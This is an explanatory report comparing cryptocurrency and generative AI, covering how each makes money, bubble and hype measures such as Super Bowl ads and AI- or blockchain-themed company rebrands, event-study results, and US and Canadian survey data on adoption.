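# Cryptocurrency and AI compared: what the data on use and profit show

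## Cryptocurrency, AI products and the ways each makes money

Cryptocurrency and generative artificial intelligence (AI) both drew very large sums of money and much publicity in the 2010s and 2020s. They have little in common technically. People compare them because the AI boom started just as a crypto boom was collapsing, because some of the same investors backed both, and because critics who had seen crypto fall short of its promises expected the same of AI. The charge that AI is "the new crypto" can mean that few people really use it, that its share prices are inflated, or that only the sellers profit, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

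### Tokens and chatbots

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that many computers keep, rather than in a bank's books. People hold tokens in a wallet, which is an address or an app, and one person can have many. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, the long-time crypto critic Molly White writes that this design gives up speed and low cost to resist censorship and let parties who do not trust one another cooperate.

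Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, dates from 2009. No company issues it, it pays no interest or dividends, and its software periodically halves the rate at which new coins are created. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and holds reserves to back the promise. Its price should never rise, so people don't profit just by holding one. A memecoin has no product or income behind it, and people buy it because it is popular or because they hope to resell it at a profit. A surge in memecoins increased the number of tokens in existence from 20,000 in 2022 to more than 27 million by December 2025, according to *So much of crypto is not even real* (Najarian and Bruzzesi, 2025).

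Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that produces text, code, images or actions on request. Each product runs on a model, a program that developers train on a huge body of text and other data. Training is expensive, and so is inference, the computing work of generating each answer, so the seller's costs grow with use far more than they do for ordinary software. Customers pay to use the product rather than to resell it at a profit, either by monthly subscription or by volume. Sellers measure volume in "tokens", which here are fragments of text, unrelated to crypto tokens.

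### Where the money comes from

People can make money from a technology in four ways: by reselling an asset at a higher price, charging fees on trades, selling a service, or using the technology to do their own work better.

Resale is profitable only if a later buyer pays more. The year-long price series behind 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitcoin crashes 10.4% to $52,752, its lowest price of the year* (2026) opens at about $93,453. Someone who bought one bitcoin at that price and sold it on 3 December 2026 for about $52,753 would have lost about $40,700, or 44%. Bitcoin paid no income to offset the loss, and whoever sold at the opening price had already received the $93,453.

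Marketplace operators collect fees whether prices rise or fall. If a platform charges 1% on every trade and a customer buys a memecoin for $100 and later sells it for $60, the customer loses $41.60, of which the platform collects $1.60 in fees. Because a memecoin yields no income, its traders as a group can never withdraw more than they put in, and fees reduce the amount they can withdraw.

A company that sells a service, such as an electricity company, makes money when customers pay to use it. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026), a newsletter by a severe critic of AI companies' finances, cites revenue at OpenAI of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second. Such revenue is evidence that customers wanted the product at the price offered, but it does not show whether that price covered the cost.

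White gives two examples of AI helping with White's own work. ChatGPT wrote a short Python program to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and the program ran after White changed only the file path. Claude proofread a newsletter and listed eight problems, of which four were real mistakes and a fifth was a real mistake inside a quotation. In such cases the user saves a few minutes or gets a cleaner page, and these gains don't appear in any company's accounts. Economists use the term consumer surplus for what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it.

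Crypto makes money mainly through resale and trading fees. Najarian and Bruzzesi, two crypto investors with an interest in playing this down, estimate that memecoins account for as much as 60% or more of daily application revenue on Solana, one of the larger blockchains. They also concede that the three most successful retail applications of the period, Pump.fun (for launching memecoins), Hyperliquid (for trading with borrowed money) and Polymarket (for betting on events), all fed speculation. Stablecoins are the main exception, since people can use them to send dollars abroad and care only about the speed and the fee.

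With AI, more of the money comes from services and people's own work, because the product itself has no resale price, though shares in AI companies do. Investors who bought into OpenAI in late October 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, will gain only if later buyers pay more or the company eventually earns enough to reward them. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026), published that month, takes its title from traders' slang, common in crypto, for late buyers whose money lets earlier holders cash out, and applies the term to Anthropic's coming sale of shares to the public.

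### Hype, adoption and bubbles

Hype is talk and promotion that exaggerate what a product can do at the time. In 2024 Microsoft ran a Super Bowl commercial in which someone asks its Copilot assistant to write the code for a 3D open-world game. White typed the request into GitHub Copilot and got an apology and a short script that moved one object around. Coding tools improved greatly over the next two years, so the date of such a test matters. *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) describes many more examples of hype from the January 2026 Consumer Electronics Show, including a laundry-folding robot that its maker, LG, did not intend to sell.

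Adoption is the number of people or firms that use a product and, ideally, keep using it. It is usually measured in active users, meaning those who used the product at least once in a stated period such as a week. Ownership does not count as use, since a bitcoin can sit in a wallet for three years and a firm can buy AI subscriptions for staff who never log in.

Fundamental value is what an asset is worth for the income or services it will yield, apart from resale. An investor who wants a 5% return will pay $100 for a share that yields $5 a year forever, because 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. Bitcoin yields no income, so its fundamental value depends on services that are hard to price, such as moving money without a bank's permission, while the fundamental value of a memecoin is close to zero.

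A speculative bubble is a rise in price above fundamental value, sustained by buyers who expect to resell at an even higher price. Suppose the share with $5 of yearly income trades at $160. This is a bubble if buyers pay that much because they expect to resell the share for $200 next year. If they instead wrongly expect the income to reach $8 a year, they have made a bad forecast, though the crash that follows may look the same from outside.

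Shares in companies that sell a useful technology can still collapse, as internet shares did in 2000. A change in price is not evidence of a change in use either. A bitcoin payment worked the same way when bitcoin traded at $93,453 as when it traded at $52,753. The Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, fell by more than 4% in a day, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). That fall is no reason to think people used chatbots less that day.

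### Two booms, one calendar

Bitcoin had several booms before the best-remembered one, from 2020 to 2022. The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *What Should We Have Learned from the Collapse of the New Economy*, sees a striking parallel between technology journalism in those years and *WIRED* magazine's in the last years of the dot-com boom. A string of crypto collapses made headlines through 2022, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Crypto then recovered alongside the AI boom. Bitcoin peaked in October 2025 and by 23 November 2026 had been declining for 411 days, its longest slide ever, according to *Bitcoin's 411-Day Decline Is Its Longest Ever* (Daodu, 2026). AI valuations kept climbing for about a year after that peak, and OpenAI's rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in October. Then AI shares fell too. On 6 November, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*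 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq had entered a correction, a fall of at least a tenth from its recent high, after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centers. Anthropic's record share offering did not lift the market, which fell for a fifth straight session on 19 November (*Wall Street ends sharply lower*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 4 December the chipmaker Nvidia led another drop after a report that it would delay a quarterly filing (*Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day bitcoin fell to $40,907 (*Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week*, EconoTimes, 2026).

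### The dispute over the comparison

Zitron is the best-known writer to treat AI as a repeat of crypto, and he is a critic of both. Crypto's promoters liked to compare their product with the early internet, a comparison Zitron called the biggest lie in cryptocurrency in *It's Like The Early Days Of The Internet*. He made the link to AI in mid-2024, in *The Rot-Com Bubble*. He argued that technology companies had found one enormous market after another until about 2018, that investors had come to demand the same growth forever, and that when the markets ran out, the companies sold stories instead. One story was that non-fungible tokens (NFTs, which record ownership of items such as digital images) would replace physical collectibles. Next came the metaverse, a virtual world on which Meta spent tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the metaverse an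 extraordinary breakthrough in 2021, and the company dropped it for AI two years later.

On this account, the sellers' need for a new growth story links AI to cryptocurrency. Zitron grants that generative AI has "the hint of utility", and thinks this is why it could absorb so much more money than its predecessors. The argument is a good reason to distrust the advertising, but not to think the product is poor, since a company desperate for growth can still make something people want.

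Zitron's financial case is stronger. *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)* reported from OpenAI's audited accounts that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13.07 billion in revenue, or about $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. A company with losses like these depends on new investment, and *Running Dry* argues that the boom ends when the investment does. In October 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion and raised $11 billion. Zitron also objects to run-rate revenue, which projects a recent month's or quarter's revenue over a full year. A firm can choose a flattering period and count sales through partners in different ways. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) cites a $70 billion figure for OpenAI that fell to $50 billion within days, once it became clear that the larger number included the share of sales that cloud partners keep.

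In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts and found them badly wrong. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as dying and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Over the following year Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion to $201 billion and its operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) from $69 billion to $83 billion. Google and Microsoft also grew. Luu also lists Zitron's false claim in January 2026 that AI models were basically the same as a year earlier. Zitron's 2024 forecast is also hard to reconcile with evidence he cited more recently. *Exit Liquidity* quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who finds profit margins rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the rest of the S&P 500. But the health of Meta or Google is weak evidence of whether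 OpenAI can cover its costs before investors lose patience, which remains an open question.

White had spent years writing about cryptocurrency, which White thought had almost no practical function, and tried AI tools to avoid assuming that they were the same. In spring 2024, White concluded that AI was "more broadly useful than blockchains" and about as handy as an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern, but fell far short of what its sellers claimed. White thinks critics who dismiss AI outright weaken their own case, because readers who have found it helpful stop listening. White objects to the electricity and water it uses, its reliance on badly paid workers to label data, and the machine-made junk that fills the web. White also asks whether much of the work that AI does well needed doing at all, as when one person uses it to write an email and another uses it to read the same email.

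White concluded that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a tool that is only "kind of useful". Part of that is now out of date. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion on the stricter count, and Anthropic had told investors in August that it had reached $65 billion, with tools far more capable than the ones White tried. Run rates are projections, and the two companies count differently, but both have large sales. The costs White listed do not depend on how good the tools are, and higher sales do not remove them.

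In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, Bateman and Zitron (2025) disagreed less about whether language models can do anything than about how useful they are and whether that justifies their cost. Jon Bateman, the host, had recently married and used ChatGPT to work out whether to file taxes jointly or separately. Zitron called this a better search engine and a frightening place to get tax advice. Bateman answered that a search engine cannot take in two incomes, student loans and the tax rates of one part of Maryland and calculate the result. He also asked whether one could believe there was an investment mania and still think the underlying technology was sound. Zitron conceded that language models do "somewhat interesting things in some cases" but said nothing Bateman described was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

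Others think people underrate crypto. Najarian and Bruzzesi, partners at the crypto investment firm Raptor Digital, admit that most of the field "still isn't" real, but point to more than $280 billion in stablecoins and to banks and asset managers rushing to respond. They expect payments to move to blockchains because transfers there are faster and cheaper. As crypto investors, they profit if others come to agree. The $280 billion is the total value of stablecoins in existence, and it doesn't show how much is used for payments such as wages and how much sits in trading accounts.

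White criticizes crypto's professional promoters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a podcast and a newsletter to argue for crypto, and White wrote that it was hoping to lure in "the next greater fool", meaning the later buyer on whom every resale profit depends. White thinks blockchains are useful for gambling on token prices and for payments that no one can reverse, but does not find either especially desirable. Irreversible payments might well be desirable to someone whose bank account a government has frozen.

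## How excitement about each technology has been measured

Researchers can measure excitement separately from adoption by tracking what people look up, what companies advertise and what companies call themselves. Economists have studied company names most closely, because the share price on the day of a name change shows how investors reacted.

### Searches, filings and commercials

Bitcoin's price rose from $900 in January 2017 to more than $19,500 that December. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (Cheng, De Franco, Jiang and Lin, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that "bitcoin" was Google's second most searched news term that year, behind "Hurricane Irma". Searches for "bitcoin", "blockchain" and "cryptocurrency" followed the price closely and peaked in the same month. A rising price also tends to bring in new users, so a surge in searches may only reflect the price.

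Searches for AI are harder to interpret than searches for bitcoin. People who typed "bitcoin" into Google in 2017 probably wanted a price or an explanation, but people who type "ChatGPT" may only want to open it, so a rise in searches can reflect more use as well as more curiosity. Researchers also can't compare those searches with a market price, as Cheng and colleagues did for bitcoin, because ChatGPT isn't traded.

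Analysts also count how many companies mention a term on earnings calls, where executives discuss quarterly results with investors. Such counts are easy to inflate, and an executive who mentions AI may be selling it, buying it or answering a question about it. Official filings are a stricter source. US-listed companies must report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, on Form 8-K. Cheng and colleagues searched the 8-Ks from January 2009 to June 2018 and found 736, from 224 companies, that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. The number of first mentions rose and fell shortly after bitcoin's price did.

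Super Bowl commercials are a cruder measure, but they can be compared across three booms. In *Super Bowl Ads as a Bubble Warning*, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, counts 14 to 19 internet-related commercials in the January 2000 game, depending on the definition. One of the advertisers, the online pet shop Pets.com, went public eleven days later and closed in November. For the February 2022 game, the crypto exchange FTX hired the comedian Larry David, and its rival Crypto.com hired the basketball player LeBron James to tell viewers that fortune favors the brave. Before the end of the year, FTX had collapsed and police had arrested its founder. In the February 2026 game, 15 commercials featured AI services, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Another advertiser, AI.com, shares a founder with Crypto.com.

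Lamont worries when commercials encourage the public to speculate, as stockbrokers' commercials did in 2000 and crypto exchanges' did in 2022. He does not treat every wave of commercials as a warning. Hard seltzer commercials were common in 2021 and 2022, and no bubble in seltzer shares followed. By that test, the AI commercials are a mixed case. They promoted products that people could use right away, but Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares, and research by one of Lamont's colleagues found that a Super Bowl commercial can raise the advertiser's share price. Lamont advised readers to watch out if a wave of AI share offerings followed, though two earlier booms are too few to establish a rule.

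### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. The researcher first uses an earlier period to work out how the share normally moves when the market moves, then subtracts that expected movement from what happened around the announcement. In the most common version,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

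where β is how strongly the share responds to the market and α is its usual drift when the market is flat.

In an invented example, a furniture maker whose shares have a β of 1.5 and an α of zero announces that it will add ".ai" to its name. That day the market rises 2% and the share rises 20%, from $10 to $12. The expected gain was 1.5 × 2% = 3%, so the abnormal return is 17%. The next day the market falls 1% and the share falls 4%, to $11.52. The expected fall was 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%. Adding the two days gives a cumulative abnormal return of 14.5%. Some researchers instead compound the returns, to match what an investor who held the share would have earned. The share gained 15.2% over the two days against an expected 1.5%, so the buy-and-hold abnormal return is 13.7%.

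Any one company may have had other news that day, so researchers average over many companies to cancel out unrelated news. They then follow the shares for some weeks. If the gain disappears, investors probably overreacted. If it lasts, investors may have learned something true about future profits, or they may still be wrong. Older studies of ordinary name changes found abnormal returns under 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The method measures a share against the market, so it cannot show whether the whole market is overpriced during a boom.

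### Dotcom and blockchain names

Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 firms that added ".com" to their names in 1998 and 1999. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), they found cumulative abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Firms with little internet business gained about as much as firms with a lot, which is odd if investors were judging the businesses. The gains did not fade, and they called the increase permanent, but that describes the period after each announcement, not the crash in internet shares that began in March 2000. Lamont, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, adds that almost all 95 traded over the counter, outside the major exchanges. Prices of very small companies often jump for no good reason, so a 74% gain is less remarkable for them than for a large company.

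For blockchain, Cheng and colleagues studied announcements in filings rather than name changes. They classified the 82 firms in their final sample by each firm's first blockchain 8-K. They labelled a firm "Existing" if it already had a significant commitment to blockchain or a record in it, such as a product or an acquisition, and "Speculative" if it had neither. Speculative firms often offered only a vague plan. They made up 77% of the firms that disclosed and drove the surge in disclosures after January 2017.

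The *Management Science* version of Lin's *Riding the blockchain mania* (2019) reports that shares in the Speculative firms rose in the first seven days and lost most of the gain over the next 30. The rise was larger when bitcoin was doing well. Shares in the Existing firms hardly reacted. The researchers think this was because investors already knew about those firms' blockchain work and learned little from the filing. They think shares in the Speculative firms rose because people wanted shares connected to blockchain and few such companies existed, so buyers bid up whatever was available. Afterwards, shares in the Speculative firms tracked bitcoin less closely than those in the Existing firms, so people who bought them for their connection to crypto got less of one than they might have expected.

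We would expect the gains to fade if the vague announcements had temporarily fooled investors. The fading does not show that blockchain itself was worthless, and Cheng and colleagues say their study has no bearing on whether anyone should invest in it. They caution, however, that few firms had developed successful blockchain projects. Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation*, likewise start from the observation that there was little evidence of companies creating significant value for shareholders by adopting blockchain.

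The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small drinks maker at risk of being delisted from Nasdaq. In December 2017 it renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp. It had no blockchain partner, planned to keep making iced tea, and said only that it was in the early stages of exploring blockchain opportunities. The change raised its share price by almost 300% according to Lamont, almost 400% according to Financial Mail (2026), and more than 400% according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*. The figures probably differ because some measure to the day's high and others to the close. Nasdaq, the SEC and the FBI opened investigations, and by 2021 investors could no longer trade the shares on an exchange.

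### AI names

Lamont found 33 companies on major US exchanges that took AI-themed names between 2023 and April 2026: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in early 2026. He also cites a study by Erdinc Akyildirim and colleagues that found 31 crypto-themed name changes between 2015 and 2019. The counts are not strictly comparable, but by this measure AI has not obviously been a bigger craze than crypto. Several of the companies replaced one fashionable term with another. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI, and BIT Mining became SOLAI. Lamont knew of no spectacular rise in share price from the changes he lists from before April 2026.

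Allbirds, a wool sneaker maker once valued at more than $4 billion, agreed in March 2026 to sell most of its assets for $39 million and planned to dissolve. On 15 April it announced that it would instead become NewBird AI, a provider of computing power for AI. It had never offered an AI product and had no experience of running data centers (Fortune, 2026). Its shares closed up 582%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026), and its market value rose from $22 million to $148 million.

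Subtracting the market's movement makes almost no difference to a jump this large, but enthusiasm for AI may not account for all of it. According to Intelligize, short sellers held almost a fifth of the stock. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A sudden rise forces many of them to buy at once, which pushes the price higher still, so some of that day's buyers may have been short sellers.

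The shares fell 24.6% the next day (The Star, *Myseum takes flight after Allbirds in fresh AI rebrand wave*, 2026) but were still at about five times their price before the announcement. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, hired a new chief executive and doubled its financing to $100 million. It still had no customers or data centers, according to *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026). After its August results the shares traded at roughly $2.50 to $2.80, down from a high of $24.31 within the past year, and the company's market value was about $30 million (Stock Analysis, *Smartbird, Inc (BIRD)*). The fall of almost 90% overstates what shareholders lost, because the company also planned to pay them a special dividend from the sale of its shoe business, and paying out cash lowers a company's share price. Even so, nearly all the value that the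 announcement added was gone within about four months.

*AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026) covers at least 28 US-listed companies that rebranded or pivoted toward AI from 2023 on. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion (106%) more than in the week before the change. By July 2026 they had lost more than half of that gain, and seven were worth less than before they rebranded.

These figures resemble the blockchain result, but they do not come from an event study. Farran measures each company at its peak, and any volatile share will reach a peak that makes its gain look large at some point after any chosen date. He also doesn't subtract the general rise in AI shares, so part of the gain might have come without a new name. A combined total can also depend heavily on a few larger companies. Farran finds former crypto miners, such as Cipher Digital, more convincing. Miners are paid in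 new coins for running the computers that maintain a blockchain, so they already had the buildings and electricity supply that AI data centers need. The largest cloud companies want that capacity, which gives these firms paying customers.

### False claims and vague ones

In January 2018 the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, drew attention to public companies that had started announcing blockchain plans without any meaningful record in the field. Such announcements are hard to regulate because they can be vague without being false. Long Blockchain had said openly that it was only exploring blockchain, and Allbirds announced a business that it meant to build. Lamont has no reason to doubt that the companies now turning to AI are sincere, but he finds the size of the changes in their share prices implausible, given how little new information they had released.

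"AI washing" is the practice of overstating how much a company or its product relies on AI. When a firm says it already uses AI but does not, the SEC has a simpler case because the statement is false. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. By July 2026, Farran writes, the SEC had stepped up its enforcement and was warning companies not to exaggerate. Such false claims work because customers or investors want AI, but that demand is not evidence that real AI would have served them any better.

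### Why a name says little about the technology

Investors sometimes buy a stock because of its name without checking what the company does. Shares of Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey industrial machinery company, swung on news about the territory of Greenland. Shares of several companies with "quantum" in their names but no part in quantum computing soared when that field became popular in late 2024. Lamont uses these cases against the argument that investors are responding sensibly to news about profits, since these companies had no such news. Price moves like these don't show whether investors think a technology works.

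Company name changes are also a poor guide to whether a technology is useful. Around 1960 American companies gave themselves electronic-sounding names. American Music Guild, which sold phonographs door to door, became Space-Tone, and its shares went from $2 to $14 within a few weeks of their first sale. The internet and blockchain set off similar rushes of new names, but electronics and the internet went on to change daily life far more than blockchain has. In the two formal studies, the share price gains from internet names lasted longer than those from blockchain names. Many dotcom shares were still overpriced, even though the internet itself proved useful.

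The names may be somewhat more useful as evidence about the prices of other shares. Shares in Myseum, a messaging company with annual revenue of $550, rose 129% when it became Myseum.AI. Nvidia's revenue was $216 billion, so the two businesses have little in common. But Lamont recalls that in 1999 the wild trading in tiny internet companies was a clue that investors were overpaying for Cisco, a large and profitable one. In April 2026 he still doubted that there was a bubble, because companies had not yet begun issuing shares on a large scale. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that by June he was sounding the alarm, just before the rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public.

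## Surveys of how many people and firms use each

Surveys are more direct evidence of adoption than searches or company names, which can surge without anyone taking up the product. But survey results depend heavily on the question. Under three reasonable definitions of use, the share of American adults who use crypto is 19%, 10% or 2%. Estimates of AI use in American business at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%.

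### Holding crypto and spending it

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has asked about crypto in its annual household survey since 2021. *Banking*, a chapter of its report on the 2025 survey, reports that 10% of adults had bought, held or used crypto in the past year. Respondents could pick more than one answer. Nine percent had bought it or held it as an investment, 2% had used it to buy something or make a payment, and 1% had sent it to friends or family. In all, 2% of adults had paid with it or sent it to friends or family, so roughly four in five crypto users had only bought or held it. A third of those who sent it to friends or family had sent some abroad, which is about one adult in 300.

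The share of people who used crypto at all was 12% in 2021, 10% in 2022, 7% in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Nearly all of the change was in the share who invested in it, which fell after the collapses of 2022 and rose again as prices recovered. The share who used it for payments stayed at 1% or 2%. We would expect this pattern if most people buy crypto in the hope that its price will rise. Bitcoin's price began a long fall in October 2025, so the number of holders may well have fallen since.

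Crypto's supporters often say that it can serve people whom banks do not reach. About 6% of American adults have no bank account, and neither does their spouse or partner. Of these adults, 28% used money orders or check-cashing shops and only 6% used crypto for transactions, though that was more than the 2% of people with accounts who did. Because the group is small, it accounts for only about one in six of the people who pay with crypto.

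The Federal Reserve also asked people who had paid with crypto for their main reason. The most common was that the recipient preferred it (26%), followed by speed (19%), privacy (17%) and cost (14%). Another 9% said it was safer, and 7% said they did not trust banks. The recipient might be a relative, a shop or, in some cases, a scammer. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City had found that the share citing the recipient's preference rose from about 20% in 2022 to more than 35% in 2024, and concluded that people were paying with crypto more passively. The drop to 26% a year later weakens that conclusion, but so few people answered that chance could move the figures by several points.

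Over a shorter period, very few people pay with crypto. The Federal Reserve cites a 2024 payments diary in which 0.3% of adults had paid with crypto in the past month, compared with 5% who had used money orders and 83% who had used cash.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, gets a higher number because it asks about a longer period. Faverio (2026), in *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto*, reports that 19% of adults had "ever invested in, traded, or used" a cryptocurrency as of January 2026, up from 16% in 2021 (question wording from Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who bought $20 of bitcoin in 2017 and sold it a week later still counts, so the total rarely falls. It rose slightly over the same years in which the Federal Reserve's yearly figure fell from 12% to 10%.

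In 2023, Pew found that 17% of US adults had ever used crypto and that 31% of that group no longer held any, according to Blockworks' *Majority of US Adults View Crypto as Unsafe, Survey Says*. That would leave about 12% of adults still holding crypto, well above the 7% that the Federal Reserve found that year. Even careful surveys can differ by several points on similar questions.

Crypto use also varies widely by sex and age. Among men aged 30 to 49, 40% have used it, compared with 17% of women that age and 6% of women aged 50 and over. Publicity does not seem to have affected the total much. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about crypto fell from 29% in March 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed, to 21% in January 2026, while the share who had ever used it barely changed.

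### Chatbots at home and AI at work

Pew asked its standing panel of Americans about chatbots a month after asking the same panel about crypto. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day. In the summer of 2024, 33% said they had "ever used" a chatbot. The 2026 figure counts people who "ever use" one, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. The newer wording should leave out more of the people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, which would make the rise look smaller than it was. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026.

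The most common use of chatbots was searching for information (42% of adults), and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Pew did not count people as chatbot users for reading the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Including them would have raised the share of chatbot users, since 60% of adults read the summaries. But the summaries appear without being requested, so reading one is weak evidence of demand.

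Many people use AI without enthusiasm. Forty percent of adults expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expect it to help. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do and are more pessimistic about it. People can ask a chatbot to summarize a document without believing in AI's future, whereas buying a token to resell it requires believing in the token's future, at least for a while.

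The polling firm Gallup has the longest regular series of surveys on AI use at work. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported shares of 45%, 23% and 10% a year earlier, from a sample of 23,068 workers. Daily use was 44% in the technology industry, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the seven other industries.

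### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation and asks each whether it used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% had used it and 28.2% expected to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In retail it was around 14% in the spring (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

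Other surveys produce far higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

These numbers can all be correct even though they differ. For example, an economy with 99 small firms of ten workers each and one large firm of 1,010 has 2,000 workers. If the large firm and 18 of the small ones use AI, then 19% of firms use it. Those 19 firms employ 1,190 people, or about 60% of workers. If half the staff at each of them use it, about 30% of all workers do. Jobs in the American economy are also concentrated in large firms. Allen shows that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of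 firms but have 56% of the jobs, and that they are also the most likely to use AI.

Weighting by employment closes only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own survey this way, which raises the share from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure. Some respondents to the Census survey don't know what their colleagues are doing, and 10% to 11% answered that they did not know. Others may think the question refers to more serious uses than drafting an email. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

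The workers' answers suggest that the Census figure is too low. If 41% of workers use AI in their jobs, at least about 41% of workers are in firms where somebody uses it, which is more than the Census figure of 32%. Either the Census Bureau misses a good deal of casual use or the household survey overstates use. Gallup's figures from the same months were a little higher than the household survey's, so I think the first explanation is more likely.

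The largest numbers come from the least representative samples. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Benaich also reports that 55.9% of customers of Ramp, a company that provides business payment cards, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the sample is Ramp's own customers. Payment records are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, though a business with a single $20 subscription counts as a user.

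Firms and workers outside the United States use AI too. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used it. The share of Canadian workers using generative AI at work rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, according to HCAMag's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year*.

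### One survey that covered both

Statistics Canada has asked businesses about blockchain and AI in the same questionnaire, which avoids most of the problems of comparing the two. *Information and communication technologies used by businesses, Canada, 2021* ranks AI tenth and blockchain last of 15 technologies by use, with blockchain below 3D printing and advanced robotics. *Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2023* (2024) reports that 7% of businesses with five or more employees used AI in 2023, three percentage points more than in 2021, so about 4% used AI in 2021 and a smaller share used blockchain.

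A separate Statistics Canada survey (2023) covered 50 advanced technologies in 15 groups. Blockchain again comes last in the survey's chart of adoption rates, just below nanotechnology, and AI is several places higher.

In 2021, Canadian firms used AI more than blockchain, even though crypto was near the top of a boom and ChatGPT did not exist. "AI" then meant older tools such as image recognition and sales forecasting. These surveys don't cover households, and they measure blockchain as a business tool, so they may miss firms that accept payment in crypto without running blockchain software of their own. People in countries with high inflation or unreliable banks may have much more use for dollar stablecoins than Americans or Canadians do.

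### Comparing like with like

The table pairs the closest measures available for the two technologies.

| Kind of use | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any use, at any time | Faverio, January 2026: 19% of US adults have invested in, traded or used it | Pew Research Center, February 2026: 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot |
| Any use within a year | Federal Reserve, 2025: 10% of US adults bought, held or used it | Gallup, August 2026: 53% of US employees used it at work |
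| Use within a year, leaving out people who only held it | Federal Reserve, 2025: 2% of US adults paid or sent money with it | The same 53%, because nobody holds a chatbot as an investment |
| Recent or frequent use | Payments diary, 2024: 0.3% of US adults paid with it in the past month | Gallup, August 2026: 32% of US employees use it at least a few times a week |
| Daily use | No equivalent | Pew Research Center, February 2026: 24% of US adults use a chatbot |
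| Use by firms | Statistics Canada, 2021: blockchain last of 15 technologies | Statistics Canada, 2021: AI tenth of 15, at about 4% of firms |

The first row gives the fairest comparison for people, since both surveys used the same pollster and panel at almost the same date. The second row compares crypto use among all adults with AI use among employees only. Roughly six in ten American adults have a job, so even if no one without a job used AI, Gallup's 53% would come to about 32% of all adults, or three times the share for crypto.

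The figure for crypto use depends on whether holding it counts as using it. A crypto investor might argue that it does, as with gold, and that 10% is therefore the right figure. But promoters have also sold crypto as a way to pay, and the relevant figure for that claim is the 2% who pay with it.

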